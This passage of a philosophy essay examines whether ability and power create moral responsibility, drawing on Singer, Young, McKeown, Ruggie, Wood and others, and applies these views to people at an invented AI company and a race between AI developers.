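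"Least cost" could mean the least money or the smallest share of a person's savings. Sam would lose the least money, but £20 is about 0.7% of his savings, while £1,000 is 0.02% of Tara's. Wenar's phrase "most easily" also leaves open how to compare a cheaper rescue with a more reliable one. Sending Ruth instead of Sam costs £3,980 more and raises the boy's chance of survival by five percentage points. Over twenty such rescues, sending Ruth would save about one more life for roughly £80,000. Most people would probably think that worth paying, so Ruth should go, and Tara could reasonably pay for the engine.

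People at an AI company can differ in the same way. The chief executive may be the most effective at stopping a project. A researcher who has already accepted a job elsewhere may lose the least by objecting to it, and the person with the most money may be an investor who has never visited the office.

### Great power and great responsibility

In *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum defend the Spider-Man saying. In the story, Peter Parker could easily stop a burglar but lets him run past, and the burglar later kills Peter's uncle. Mumford and Anjum think that Peter was right to blame himself but wrong to think that he caused the death. In their view, causes are powers at work, and someone who does nothing exercises no power. They give the example of an evenly matched tug of war between philosophers and theologians. When one philosopher gives up,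 the theologians win, but it is the theologians' pulling that causes their victory. The philosopher's teammates can still hold him responsible, because he could have kept pulling. If this is right, a person can be responsible for a result that she did nothing to cause.

But Mumford and Anjum do not think that ability is always enough. They point out that they could talk all day without stopping but have no responsibility to do so. They leave moral and legal theorists to decide which powers people ought to use. They claim that if a person ought to do something, her responsibility to do it increases with her ability. Arguing that ability also creates the duty requires another principle, such as Singer's.

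The argument is more convincing about duty than about blame. Mumford and Anjum give good reasons why the strongest swimmer should go in after a drowning man. She is more likely to succeed, will probably be quicker, and is less likely to get into trouble herself. They also say that if a rich man and a poor man both knowingly fail to help in a famine, both are to blame "but the richer man more", though they admit they are not sure what principle lies behind this judgement.

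The judgement seems right, but the rich man could have relieved more hunger than the other man, and giving would have been easier for him. Suppose instead that a charity asks each of them for £20, which would save one life, and that neither would miss the money. If both refuse, the rich man's other millions don't obviously make his refusal worse. Blame seems to depend on how much good a person could have done and how easily, rather than on how powerful she is in general. Wenar's own example about blame fits this. A driver who fails to report an accident is more blameworthy if she has a phone in the car than if the nearest phone is five miles back. Likewise, the chief executive may be more to blame than a researcher because she could have stopped the run reliably and easily, but her wealth and fame alone do not make her more blameworthy.

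### Asking the same people every time

If being able to help is enough, we will often ask the same people. Suppose someone gets stuck on the sandbank every week and Sam can always rescue them most cheaply. At £20 a time, he would lose £1,040 a year, more than a third of his savings.

Singer mostly accepts this. He says that in the world as it is, we ought to work full time to relieve great suffering, though we may rest if exhaustion would make us less useful. He sees this as a criticism of our ordinary standards rather than of his argument. His position is consistent, but anyone who thinks Sam has a fair complaint will not find it very persuasive.

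On Wenar's view, nobody has to bear an excessive cost, and it seems natural to count what Sam has already given as part of that cost. Wenar also replies that we shouldn't deal with every predictable emergency separately. Bill Gates doesn't have to keep paying for everyone's police and fire services until he is no longer the richest man in the country, because progressive taxation works much better. People on the coast could similarly pay for a lifeboat. Wenar adds that a fire service shouldn't always send its most skilled and enthusiastic firefighters, partly because that might be unfair to them. This is sensible, but it means fairness can limit what the most able person owes, and the least-cost principle does not explain how.

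The complaint is weaker when it comes from a chief executive. She accepted a well-paid job that includes deciding whether projects go ahead, so it is hardly unfair to expect her to keep making those decisions.

### Staying weak or ignorant

If duties follow ability, people can avoid duties by not becoming able. An airline passenger who knows how to resuscitate people would have to help someone who collapses, while one who skipped the course would not. Similarly, a chief executive might avoid a duty to prevent harm by telling her safety team to stop sending her reports.

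Mumford and Anjum reply that a person can have a duty to acquire an ability. A bystander who doesn't know first aid has no duty to perform it on a collapsed man, and might hurt him by trying. But the bystander was able to learn first aid, and if he ought to have, we may blame him for not learning it. Similarly, the chief executive had the power to keep herself informed.

It is much harder to say how many abilities a person must acquire. Most people could learn first aid, and many could have become doctors. If we all had to become as useful as possible, the problem of excessive demands would return in a worse form. Avoiding a responsibility is also not always wrong. Wenar thinks clear roles have the advantage that people who don't want to look after a child know how to avoid becoming parents. Their choice leaves no child without care, whereas the danger remains when the chief executive stops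 the reports. The reply is therefore most convincing against people who give up a power they already have, or refuse information they could easily get, while others still need protection.

### Leaving the burden to others

The man on the bench stays dry by refusing to move, and the passer-by gets wet instead. If responsibility always passes to someone else when a person refuses to act, selfish people can rely on conscientious ones to do their work for them.

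Wenar replies that the child's need is just as urgent whatever the man's reason for sitting still. Letting her drown would not make the arrangement fairer. The man remains to blame, and people may not pass a duty on to others they know will not carry it out. Wenar also makes an exception for people who have caused harm. As with the village well, whoever is best placed should deal with the emergency, but afterwards the person who caused the harm owes compensation, even if somebody else could pay more easily. If that person can't or won't pay, responsibility for helping the victim again passes to someone else.

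Singer considers a similar worry about charity, that private gifts might let governments escape their responsibilities. He thinks the opposite is more likely, because a government may conclude from a lack of private giving that its citizens don't care about famine. He adds that anyone who refuses to give for this reason should have to show that refusing will lead to government aid.

These replies are good reasons to help the victim, but the man on the bench still gains by leaving the work to others, just as the workshop's owner does if the farmer pays for everything. If the AI company's chief executive approves the run, the duty to stop it may pass to four researchers who would have to risk their jobs. They could reasonably resent her for putting them in that position, even if they stop the run and nobody is harmed.

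## The view that power sets each person's part in mending unjust structures

Thousands of people help to keep bad conditions in clothing factories going, and none of them could end those conditions alone, whereas one person can save a drowning child by wading in. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young used the garment trade to ask what each of those thousands ought to do.

In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), Young described factories where most of the workers are women and girls, often as young as 13 or 14. In busy seasons they work ten to sixteen hours a day, often for less than the legal minimum wage, and anyone who tries to organise a union risks dismissal or a beating. Young thought that factory owners who break labour laws deserve punishment, but an owner may reply that she can barely stay in business and that a competitor would undercut her if she paid more. She takes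 orders from larger firms, which take orders from still larger ones. The American retailer J.C. Penney, for example, sold shoppers clothes that it had bought through an importer. The importer passed its requirements to an exporter in the Philippines, which hired a local contractor, which divided the work among several factories.

Young used the term "structural injustice" for injustice that many people produce together while acting within shared rules and institutions. It leaves large groups at risk of domination or deprivation while giving others power or plenty, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

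### The social connection model

On what Young calls the liability model, people are responsible for a harm if they caused it by acting voluntarily and with adequate knowledge. She accepts this model for ordinary wrongs and adds another for structural injustice. On her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it. She lists five differences between the models:

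1. Finding one person liable usually clears other people. On the social connection model, convicting a manager who hired thugs to beat workers doesn't release the retailer or its customers from their responsibility.
2. Liability assumes that things were acceptable until somebody did wrong. Young's model puts normal practice itself in question, such as the habit of spending more on advertising clothes than on paying the people who make them.
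3. Judgements of liability are mostly about the past, and they lead to punishment or compensation. Social connection is mostly about the future, because the injustice is still going on.
4. The responsibility is shared. Each person bears part of it, but nobody can work out which part of the result came from her.
5. People can discharge it only by acting together. A single shopper who boycotts a brand changes nothing in the factory.

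Unlike Singer's view, Young's makes responsibility depend on taking part in the unjust structure. A hermit who made all his own clothes would have no responsibility of Young's kind for the factories, however much he could do to help. For people who do take part in the trade, how much they should do depends partly on their power.

### Why Young does not call it blame

Young had several reasons for separating this responsibility from blame. We usually can't trace one worker's unpaid overtime to a particular shopper or firm. Most people in the trade are also following normal rules, and it is hard to live in a modern economy without taking part. In a 2004 article, Young imagines a retailer's spokeswoman who issues statements of concern, a lawyer who checks its contracts and a sales clerk who flatters the customers. All of them do their jobs well, but the company has defined those jobs badly and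 left out others, such as protecting workers who try to organise.

Young's other reason is practical. People who feel accused tend to defend themselves or to accuse somebody else, which is always possible in a long supply chain. She thought executives of big retailers would be right to feel indignant if activists blamed them personally for conditions in the factories.

That seems too generous to some executives. An executive who picks a supplier for its low prices, knowing how it keeps them low, is in a very different position from the sales clerk. Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli argue in their review essay *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* that blaming a factory owner need not clear the retailer. If the retailer's demands for faster delivery and lower prices help explain why the owner runs a dangerous factory, both can be liable. Barry and Ferracioli add that the campaign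 against sweatshops succeeded partly because it blamed companies such as Nike, and that ordinary shoppers had no trouble understanding this. Even if blame always made executives defensive, they might still deserve it.

### Power, privilege, interest and collective ability

Most people take part in many unjust structures and can't work on all of them. In *Responsibility for Justice*, published posthumously in 2011, Young offered four considerations to help people decide what to do. Godoy (2013), in *Reconceiving Responsibility*, lists them as power, privilege, interest and collective ability.

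Power here means influence over the processes that produce the injustice. Young argued in 2004 that because firms such as Gap and Benetton are so large, it makes sense to expect their main decision-makers to take responsibility for working conditions. People with limited time should work on the structures they can influence most. But powerful people often gain from keeping things as they are, so Young thought people with less power may have to pressure them.

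Privileged people benefit from the structure and can usually change their habits with less hardship. For example, a rich shopper can pay more for a shirt when a poor one may have to buy the cheapest.

People who suffer an injustice have the greatest interest in ending it. Young therefore thought the garment workers share the responsibility, though they often need outside support to act on it. They also know things that outsiders don't, and she cites research suggesting that factory inspections organised by employers often fail or do harm when workers have no real say in them. Godoy thinks this consideration needs more protection against paternalism. His example is a 1990s ban on child labour, backed by the International Labour Organization, that left many children with no income overnight. Some turned to sex work or more dangerous workplaces.

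Collective ability is the ability to act through organisations that already exist. The political theorist Mara Marin retells one of Young's examples in *Structural Responsibility* (2024). Student groups campaigning against sweatshops around 2000 concentrated on their own universities, because a university has far more influence over clothing companies than a single customer does. Several universities then joined bodies that monitor factories.

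These considerations can point to different people. The chief executive of a clothing company has much power and privilege but perhaps little interest in change, while the workers have the most interest and very little power. Young gives no formula for combining the considerations. Her view supports the claim that a chief executive should do more than a clerk to change the trade, but it doesn't follow that the chief executive is more to blame for how the trade works now.

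### Nussbaum's objection

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to *Responsibility for Justice*, objected that Young could not keep blame out of her account indefinitely. Suppose a shopper learned in 2005 that she ought to help the garment workers, and by 2025 she had done nothing. Her responsibility in 2005 was about the future, but those twenty years are now in the past. On Nussbaum's view, if the shopper really had a duty, she is now guilty of neglecting it.

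Barry and Ferracioli raise a similar objection by asking whether Young would disregard what people did or failed to do in the past. If she would, people who can help now have little reason to do so, since nobody will hold their failure against them later. Disregarding the past would also be unfair, for much the same reason that Miller gave against the capacity principle. A country that had spent too much on weapons to be able to improve working conditions could leave the cost to countries that had managed their money better. If Young would take the past into account, her model is much closer to the liability model than she thought.

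Young could reply that even if the shopper is guilty of neglecting a duty to the workers by doing nothing for twenty years, she is not to blame for their low wages. Young held that responsibilities, unlike strict duties, leave people a good deal of choice about how to meet them. The shopper may have spent those years campaigning for better housing, so to show that she was guilty of neglect, we would have to look at everything she did and not only at what she did about clothes. Young also allowed us to criticise people who do too little, or whose efforts do more harm than good, as Risse (2011) reports in his review of *Responsibility for Justice*.

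These replies work quite well for the shopper, who has hundreds of good causes to choose from and little influence over any of them. They are much less convincing for the head of a clothing company, because she has far more influence over the garment trade than over anything else and can less easily say she reasonably chose another cause. If she has done nothing about the factories for twenty years, there is very little difference between criticising her and blaming her.

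### McKeown's revision

Young's best-known example is Sandy, a single mother of two who works in a shopping mall in the United States. Her landlord sells the building to a developer, and she can't find a flat she can afford within reach of her job. She may become homeless, although nobody seems to have treated her especially badly.

The political theorist Maeve McKeown thinks Young misdescribed this case. In *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), a collection she edited with Jude Browne, McKeown argues that Young combined two incompatible theories of social structure. According to the sociologist Anthony Giddens, structures exist only in what people do, much as a language exists only because people keep using it. According to the sociologist Margaret Archer, a structure is separate from people's actions and exists before they act. McKeown prefers Archer's theory. The landlord had a legal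 right to sell the building before he met Sandy, and his position gave him a reason to want high rents.

She takes her account of power from the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg. A teacher has power over her students because she grades them, but the grades would matter little if parents, universities and employers ignored them. The landlord's power likewise depends on the courts and the police. If Sandy could move into good public housing, he would have much less power over her.

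McKeown also argues that structures reward some choices and penalize others, but don't force anyone's choice. The landlord could charge less rent, but he would lose money. Sandy could campaign against evictions, but she might then get a bad reference and have nowhere to live. McKeown says that powerful agents have more "elbow room", a phrase she borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They have more resources, so they can more easily bear the consequences of acting differently, and their actions are more likely to change the structure.

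On this basis, McKeown distinguishes three types of structural injustice.

| Type | Is the injustice foreseeable or intended? | Can anyone remedy it? | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Neither | No, it would take wholesale social change | A shared political responsibility, without blame |
| Avoidable | Foreseeable, though perhaps not intended | Yes, but those who can fail to do so | Moral responsibility for those who could remedy it |
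| Deliberate | Intended, because powerful agents benefit | Yes, but those who can keep it going | Moral responsibility for those who keep it going |

Young described Sandy's case as if it were a pure structural injustice, with everyone acting under constraint and nobody able to prevent the result. McKeown thinks it is avoidable, because everyone knows that some tenants will end up like Sandy and there are ways to help them. She cites the sociologist Matthew Desmond, who found that in American housing courts about 90% of landlords have lawyers and about 90% of tenants do not. A South Bronx programme that gave families legal aid between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86% of cases. Barry and Ferracioli also trace Sandy's trouble to political choices, such as how much to spend on social housing.

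Her case would be deliberate if powerful people kept tenants like her vulnerable to keep profiting from them. McKeown thinks multinational clothing companies do this to garment workers, by lobbying governments and writing weak standards for themselves. She holds that such behaviour can be blameworthy even when it fails. A company that lobbied for worse conditions and lost the vote would still have tried to make people worse off.

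According to Bulgan and Gentile (2024), in *Structural Injustice in Contemporary Political Theory*, McKeown denies that ordinary people are morally responsible for structural injustice, though she gives them a political responsibility to develop solidarity with its victims. So while Young used power mainly to decide how much each person should do next, McKeown also uses it to decide who is open to blame.

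Her treatment of landlords is less clear. She names both landlords and the government as agents who could change the situation, but she also says that one person's action makes no difference to the structure of the housing market. Sandy's landlord could let her stay, but he couldn't make housing affordable in her city, so it would be fair to hold him responsible for evicting her but not for the shortage of affordable housing. The government could do something about the shortage, so McKeown's argument is much stronger against it.

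### Intention and domination

The philosopher Vittorio Bufacchi admires McKeown's work but thinks she says too little about intention. In *Where is the Injustice in Structural Injustice?* (2024), he points out that her three types differ mainly in how far people intend the injustice, but she never explains what intending it involves. He cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between what people intend and what they do intentionally. Suppose a retailer demands 10,000 shirts by Friday, knowing the factory will make its staff work all night. The retailer would be just as happy if the shirts arrived on time without anybody losing sleep. On Bratman's view, it may have caused the night shift intentionally without intending it.

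Under McKeown's definitions, it is hard to say whether this injustice is avoidable or deliberate. The retailer doesn't want tired workers, but it profits from an arrangement it knows will produce them. McKeown assigns moral responsibility in both cases, but the classification would still affect how much blame the retailer deserves, since most people think it worse to want someone's suffering than to accept it as a side effect.

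Bufacchi also worries that deliberate structural injustice may not be structural. The idea of structural injustice was distinctive because it allowed that people could suffer an injustice for which no particular person was responsible. If a company knowingly keeps workers poor to profit from them, this looks like an ordinary wrong that one party does to another. McKeown can reply that the company couldn't do it without the governments, banks and customers who support the trade. That seems right, but it also means that the company and its supporters may need separate judgements.

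His other main criticism is that McKeown moves too quickly from power to domination. Power is an ability to bring things about, and people can use it well or badly, whereas domination is always bad for the person under it. Someone can also get good results without having power. Bufacchi borrows an example from the political scientist Keith Dowding, in which six of the nine judges on the US Supreme Court are conservatives. The conservatives win every ideological case, but each of them has one vote, just as each liberal does. Similarly, a landlord may benefit from a housing shortage that he has no power to change.

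In the invented AI company, the chief executive's ability to cancel the training run is a power to bring about a result. She can have this power without dominating anybody, and its size doesn't depend on how she treats her staff. If responsibility grows with this sort of power, she can have a great deal of responsibility without resembling the landlord.

### Where power comes from

In *Power and Responsibility* (2009), the political theorist Jade Schiff argues that Young treats power as a resource, like money, that some people have and others lack. On that view, people without power can't be responsible, which troubles Schiff because it leaves the victims of injustice with no part in changing their own situation. She asks instead how people could become better able to respond to injustice. Giving them more resources may not be enough, since they may not see how to use them. Privileged people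 can also fail to respond, because buying clothes is so ordinary that they never connect it with a factory.

Schiff is partly unfair to Young, who explicitly gave the garment workers a share of the responsibility. But Schiff is right that people can create power as well as hold it. She draws on Hannah Arendt, who thought that power appears when people act together and vanishes when they disperse. Four of the ordinary researchers in the invented company could stop the training run by refusing together. Until they talk to one another, it is misleading to say either that they have this power or that they lack it, but they can find out whether they do.

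Marin thinks the trouble lies in how Young understood action. Young recognised that a person's position affects how much she should do, but the actions she recommended, such as speaking publicly and persuading others to join a campaign, are open to people in any position. Marin argues that the power to change a structure comes from having a position inside it. The students who campaigned against sweatshops could persuade people partly because the public thought of students as respectable and well informed. Marin holds that a person who stays in her position but refuses to do some of what it demands can disrupt the structure in a way that nobody outside it can. Her example is the "wages for housework" campaign, which addressed women as the people who did the housework.

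Success also depends on how other people understand the refusal. In the introduction to their collection, Browne and McKeown describe Marin's account of Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus. Many white Southerners saw a woman breaking the law, while supporters of the civil rights movement saw a demand for equality. Marin argues that the protest succeeded because those supporters came together to back it.

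If Marin is right, a list of the most powerful people will leave out a good deal of power. The head of research in the invented company has influence over three colleagues because of her position there, and she might lose most of it if she resigned. Bulgan and Gentile report that Marin criticises McKeown for relying too much on powerful agents to bring about change. This criticism is compatible with McKeown's claim that such agents have more room to act. For example, both the chief executive and the head of research could stop the run, but the chief executive could do it with less effort and risk.

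### A race between AI companies

Suppose several AI companies are racing to build more capable systems, and the race puts many people in serious danger. The race may not be a structural injustice, because a danger that everyone shares, including the executives, doesn't put one group at the mercy of another. It looks much more like one if the companies take most of the profit while people with no say bear most of the risk.

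The companies could then give the factory owner's excuse, that a less careful competitor would overtake them if they slowed down. Young thought this excuse had some force for a small factory on the edge of bankruptcy. She also noted the usual remedy, that the state set a minimum standard so that decent employers need not fear competition from the others. A large AI company probably has more freedom to act than the factory, and it can certainly do more to help or hinder the creation of such a standard.

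If the companies have had clear warnings, the harm from the race is foreseeable, so the race doesn't fit McKeown's definition of pure structural injustice. But if no company or government could end the race, it doesn't fit her definition of avoidable injustice either. Her definitions leave out injustices that are foreseeable but that nobody can remedy. She suggests that climate change might be pure, although scientists foresaw it decades ago, so she seems to care more about whether anyone can remedy an injustice than about whether anyone could foresee it. On that reading, a race that nobody could end would be pure, and the companies' leaders would share a responsibility to work for change without being to blame for the race itself.

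If governments could end the race by agreeing on common rules, the race would be avoidable, and governments that failed to act would be morally responsible. The leaders of AI companies would also be morally responsible, to the extent that they could have helped bring in the rules or make the race less dangerous in some other way. Their power to halt their own projects doesn't settle how responsible they are, because they may still have little power to prevent the harm.

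Some leaders might go further and lobby against common rules because the race was making them rich. They would be much like the clothing companies that McKeown accuses of deliberate injustice, and they could be blamed even if the rules passed. Another chief executive might argue publicly for the rules and accept lower profits. Being in the same race is not a reason to judge the two alike, so McKeown's types are more useful here for judging what each leader did than for classifying the whole race. Senior researchers can be judged in the same way. A government may listen to a well-known scientist because of her position at an AI company, and she can use that position to support or oppose the rules.

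## The view that ability alone creates no responsibility

On Young's view, a clothing retailer shares responsibility for garment workers because it takes part in the trade that keeps them poor, however powerful it is. Companies can also influence harms in which they have no part. For example, a mining company that pays half of a small country's taxes could perhaps get a journalist out of prison there with one telephone call. During the 2000s, people at the United Nations debated whether such a company has a duty to make the call.

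The legal scholar Stepan Wood (2012), in *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility*, traces the argument to the UN Global Compact, a scheme for companies that want to behave responsibly. In 2000, the Compact introduced the idea that a company should support human rights within its "sphere of influence". People usually drew this as concentric circles, with the company's workplace in the middle and governments at the edge. In 2003, draft UN rules used the same idea to define what companies must do. Their main drafter argued that larger companies have more influence and therefore greater responsibility. The UN's Human Rights Commission received the draft coldly, and in 2005 it asked for a special representative to clarify matters.

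### Impact and leverage

The political scientist John Ruggie was appointed. Ruggie (2008), in *Clarifying the Concepts of “Sphere of influence” and “Complicity”*, argued that people were using "influence" for two different things. A company has an impact when its own activities or relationships cause harm. It has leverage when it can influence others who are causing harm or could prevent it. If the mining company's waste poisons a river, that is an impact the company must deal with. Its ability to phone the minister of justice is leverage, which on Ruggie's view doesn't by itself oblige the company to do anything.

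Philosophers generally accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. Ruggie objected that anyone who bases duties on leverage must assume the reverse, that "can implies ought", which is much less plausible. A retired nurse may be able to visit any patient in her local hospital, but she doesn't have a duty to visit each of them. Ruggie added that, on that view, companies would become responsible for harms they had not contributed to at all. He was happy for them to help voluntarily.

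This is a good objection to the draft rules, which came close to treating influence as enough for responsibility. It is weaker against Singer, because a sceptic still has to account for the child in the pond. Wood reports that Ruggie later allowed for emergencies such as natural disasters, in which anyone able to help might temporarily have a compelling reason to do so.

Ruggie also had practical worries. In a 2010 report that Wood quotes, he imagined a large, profitable company in a small, poor country. If ability created duties, people might expect the company to run the clinics, then the schools, and eventually much of what a government does. Nobody elected the company, and the government would have less reason to learn to do these things itself. The extra work might also ruin the company. Governments could exploit the arrangement too, a practice Ruggie called "strategic gaming". A minister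 with enough money for a clinic might spend it on a palace if he expected the public to shame the company into paying for the clinic.

The worry about gaming applies to AI too, since a government could delay safety rules by arguing that the heads of AI companies can stop dangerous work themselves. The worry about legitimacy applies less widely. A chief executive doesn't need public authority to cancel her own company's training run, but she might need it to decide which of her rivals' systems the public should accept.

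### Sorell on wealth and power

In 2004, the philosopher Tom Sorell gave three arguments that wealth and power are a means of carrying out duties, not a source of them. Wood finds all three convincing.

- A company doesn't need to be rich to meet many of its obligations. A workshop with six employees can refrain from sacking a union organiser as easily as a multinational can.
- The risk of violating human rights depends on where a company works and what it does. A small firm that supplies armed guards to mines in a war zone has more to watch than a huge maker of greetings cards.
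- If obligations followed wealth, they would come and go with profits. A struggling factory could neglect its workers' safety without blame, and a giant company would lose its obligations when it fell on hard times. Sorell thinks the giant would keep them and merely become less able to meet them.

These arguments work very well for the duty not to harm one's own workers, but less well for duties to help. If a strong swimmer breaks her arm, it would be odd to say that she still has a duty to swim out to a drowning man and is merely less able to do it. Her ability seems to be part of why she had the duty.

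Sorell can probably accept this, because he thinks companies must respond to some harms they didn't cause. He argues that if a company learns that soldiers near its site are threatening people's lives or seizing their land, it may have to help, just as a tourist may have to help at the scene of a road accident. He thinks the company's duty is clearer in some ways, because the company has settled in the country, often knew about the abuses before it arrived, and can't simply drive away. So Sorell thinks wealth and power can create duties when somebody nearby urgently needs help, but not on their own.

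### The contribution principle

If ability isn't enough, the most obvious further requirement is that the person helped to cause the harm. On the contribution principle, people are responsible for repairing a harm insofar as they contributed to it. In *Applying the contribution principle*, Barry (2005) discusses what people who accept this principle should do when they don't know whether they contributed. A criminal court demands proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Barry argues that the standard should be much lower when people are suffering severe deprivation, so that even those who merely suspect that they contributed substantially should make some effort to help.

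This is a sensible rule about who should help. A rich person who wrongly suspects herself loses some money, while a poor person may lose much more if everyone waits for proof. But it would be a bad rule about blame, because suspicion alone doesn't show that anyone deserves it.

The principle is attractive partly because most people think we owe more to those we have harmed than to those we could merely help. Barry and Øverland, in *Responding to Global Poverty*, give the example of breaking an innocent person's limb. We can't justify it by saying that refraining would have required a great sacrifice, and afterwards we must do a great deal to put it right. They also distinguish doing harm from enabling it, for example by giving a government the means to hurt people. They hold that enabling harm creates stricter duties than allowing it does, though it isn't as bad as doing harm. An AI company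 that sells a system to someone who misuses it might be enabling harm in this sense.

Barry and Øverland think well-off people must make moderate sacrifices to help others in severe need, even when they haven't contributed to that need. A person can therefore accept the contribution principle without denying that ability alone can create responsibility.

The political theorist Robert Jubb, in *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, doubts that contribution is always enough for responsibility either. He imagines a supermarket that opens and undercuts the local shops. Their customers leave, the shops close, and the owners may fall into poverty. The customers caused this together, but they don't seem to owe the shopkeepers more than other citizens do. Everyone should pay for a welfare system that supports people whose businesses fail.

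*Global deprivation—whose duties?* (2008) offers the simple explanation that contributing to a harm creates a special duty only if contributing broke a duty. On this view, the customers owe nothing special because they were free to shop where they liked. But people sometimes have to pay for harm they did without doing wrong, like the man whose bonfire burned his neighbour's shed. Jubb makes the same point using the example of a dog that gets out and tears up a neighbour's washing.

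Jubb thinks people should have as much control over what they are liable for as is compatible with others having the same control. The supermarket's customers could have avoided liability only by working out the effects of every purchase. By contrast, two factories that pour waste into a river could easily have disposed of it differently, and they can afford to clean it up. If one produced 20% of the waste and the other 80%, Jubb would divide the cleanup bill in the same proportions.

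Jubb would not divide responsibility this way inside an organisation. His example is a concentration camp guard who is so bad at the job that more prisoners escape than if the post had been empty. The guard's contribution to the camp may be negative, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. Jubb holds that the guard is responsible because he took on the role and tried to perform it. Similarly, a chief executive is responsible for what her company does because her role gives her the power to direct it.

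This seems right, and it avoids measuring what people did by how long it took. In the invented AI company, the chief executive signed a form while the researchers worked for months, but it would be absurd to make her liable for only a few seconds' worth of the harm. Jubb is discussing who should pay for a harm, so his argument doesn't show that she is more to blame for it. But a person can, as he does, give weight to power without thinking that power is enough to create responsibility. Jubb rejects "from each according to their ability" as a general rule because it would leave people too little room to live as they please.

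### Bridgman's objection

A senior researcher might agree that chief executives have such a role but deny that scientists do. The physicist Percy Bridgman defended a position like this soon after the atomic bombing of Japan. In *Scientists and Social Responsibility*, a talk he later published as an essay, Bridgman (1946) rejected the idea that scientists have a special duty to make sure society uses their discoveries well.

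According to Jalloh (2024), in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, Bridgman accepted that scientists may be causally responsible for the results of their discoveries but denied that this creates a moral obligation. If scientists had a duty to control how people use their work, he argued, society would have a right to demand this of them and to punish them if they failed. He thought no free society could have such a right over anyone's labour. He was suspicious of the Marxist slogan "from each according to his ability", and he feared that scientists with such a duty would no longer be free to follow their inquiries. He would leave the control of atomic energy to politicians and officials, because they already decided which research to fund and which industries to regulate.

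J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, partly agreed with Bridgman. In *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948), he wrote that physicists felt a "peculiarly intimate responsibility" for atomic weapons. But he also thought that no scientist can tell what her research will eventually produce, apart from knowledge, and that scientists who tried to take responsibility for the results had achieved very little.

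The philosopher Heather Douglas has criticised Bridgman for exempting scientists from the duty to avoid recklessness and negligence, which everyone else has. She sees no reason for the exemption. According to Jalloh, she also argues that scientists are often the people best able to judge what their research may lead to. Jalloh replies that this gives them no special duty as scientists. If only one person is close enough to save a drowning child, that person ought to do it, but being the closest person isn't a role with duties of its own. The reply is correct, but it doesn't free researchers from the duty, since the person closest to the child still has to save it.

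Bridgman's objection is strongest when a scientist discovers a fact and other people later find a terrible use for it. The head of research in the invented company is in a different position because she is helping to build a particular system, has read the warnings about it, and can refuse to take part. Holding her responsible does not mean expecting her to control what the whole of society does with an idea.

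Bridgman's own conduct also suggests that scientists can't leave everything to politicians. Jalloh describes his wartime measurements of how uranium and plutonium behave under very high pressure, and concludes that this kind of work contributed directly to the type of bomb dropped on Nagasaki. On the contribution principle, that would connect him to the victims of the bombing whether or not scientists have special duties. In 1946, before nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll, Bridgman wrote to the physicist Hans Bethe about the fear that a bomb might make the ocean explode. He worried that scientists would be allowing an enormous risk without doing everything in their power to guard against it. His main concern was that the public would then turn against science, but he clearly thought scientists should check whether such an explosion was possible.

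### Wood's four conditions

Wood agrees with Ruggie that being able to help isn't enough. If it were, a prosperous Canadian company with no business in Cambodia would have to improve the lives of Cambodian children simply because it could. But he denies that a company must have contributed to a harm before it has any duty to act. On his view, a company has a responsibility to use its leverage when four conditions hold:

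1. It has a morally significant connection to the people whose rights are at risk or to those who threaten them.
2. It can make a difference, either alone or with others.
3. It can do so at an acceptable cost to itself.
4. The threat to human rights is substantial.

Wood begins with the duty to rescue a stranger. This duty could fall on anybody, so people usually limit it to emergencies in which the rescuer is likely to succeed and will lose very little. Wood argues that the limits can be looser when a prior connection narrows down who has to act. A company with such a connection may have to respond to a serious threat to any human right, even if nobody's life is in danger. It may also have to accept a somewhat greater loss and act when it can improve matters only a little.

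The connection can be a relationship. If the police threaten a company's long-standing employee because of his politics, the company should speak up for him even if his politics have nothing to do with its business. A connection can also come from what the company makes. A glue manufacturer has some responsibility for children who inhale its glue, though it has never dealt with them. Several weak connections together can be enough. But Wood accepts that a Norwegian oil company working in Nigeria needn't protest when a court sentences a young woman to death by stoning, if the company has no business in her state and no connection to her case. That is hard to accept if a letter from the company would probably save her, and Singer would say that the company should write one.

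Wood's second condition covers people who can succeed only together, like the passengers in Held's subway car. In a similar case, where customers in a bar watched a rape and did nothing, he argues that each should have tried to get the others to help. By the same reasoning, an ordinary researcher in the invented AI company can't excuse herself by saying the training run would have gone ahead without her, because she could have asked three colleagues to refuse with her.

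These responsibilities are stronger when the connection is closer, the leverage greater or the threat more serious, and weaker when acting is more burdensome. They require only a reasonable effort, because a company can't guarantee what other people will do. Critics may complain that words like "substantial" and "acceptable" are too vague to guide anybody. Wood replies that companies already follow equally vague standards on negligence and financial disclosure. This is a fair reply, but judges have had many years to work out what negligence means, and a chief executive deciding whether to intervene has no similar rulings to rely on.

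Wood also answers the worry that companies would turn into governments. On Wood's account, a company is responsible only for problems it is connected to, so it doesn't have to solve every problem in a country, and meeting its own duties doesn't excuse a government that neglects its duties. This only partly resolves the case of the minister with the palace. If the mining company's own workers need the clinic, the connection is close, and the minister can still hope that the company will pay for it.

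Under the condition about cost, a company never has to close down to use its leverage. But Wood thinks a company that causes or contributes to harm must go out of business if it can't avoid the harm any other way. So even if power can create a duty without contribution, a company that contributes to harm may have to give up far more.

### The Guiding Principles of 2011

Ruggie's final proposals, the UN *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, were closer to Wood's position than Ruggie's earlier criticism suggests. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. Wood explains that they distinguish three ways a company can be involved in a harm.

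| The company's involvement | What it should do |
|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Stop or prevent it |
| It contributes to the harm | Stop contributing, and use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains |
| It has not contributed, but a business relationship directly links the harm to its operations, products or services | Use any leverage it has, try to gain some if it has none, and otherwise consider ending the relationship |

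Under the last row, companies must act on harms to which they contributed nothing. This requirement partly built on Ruggie's views in 2008, when he allowed that leverage could matter in particular circumstances. He had also refused to limit companies' duties to harms they control or directly cause, because a company could then ignore what happened at suppliers it didn't own. Once he included harms linked to a company only through its relationships, he needed to say what the company should do about them, and using its leverage was the obvious answer.

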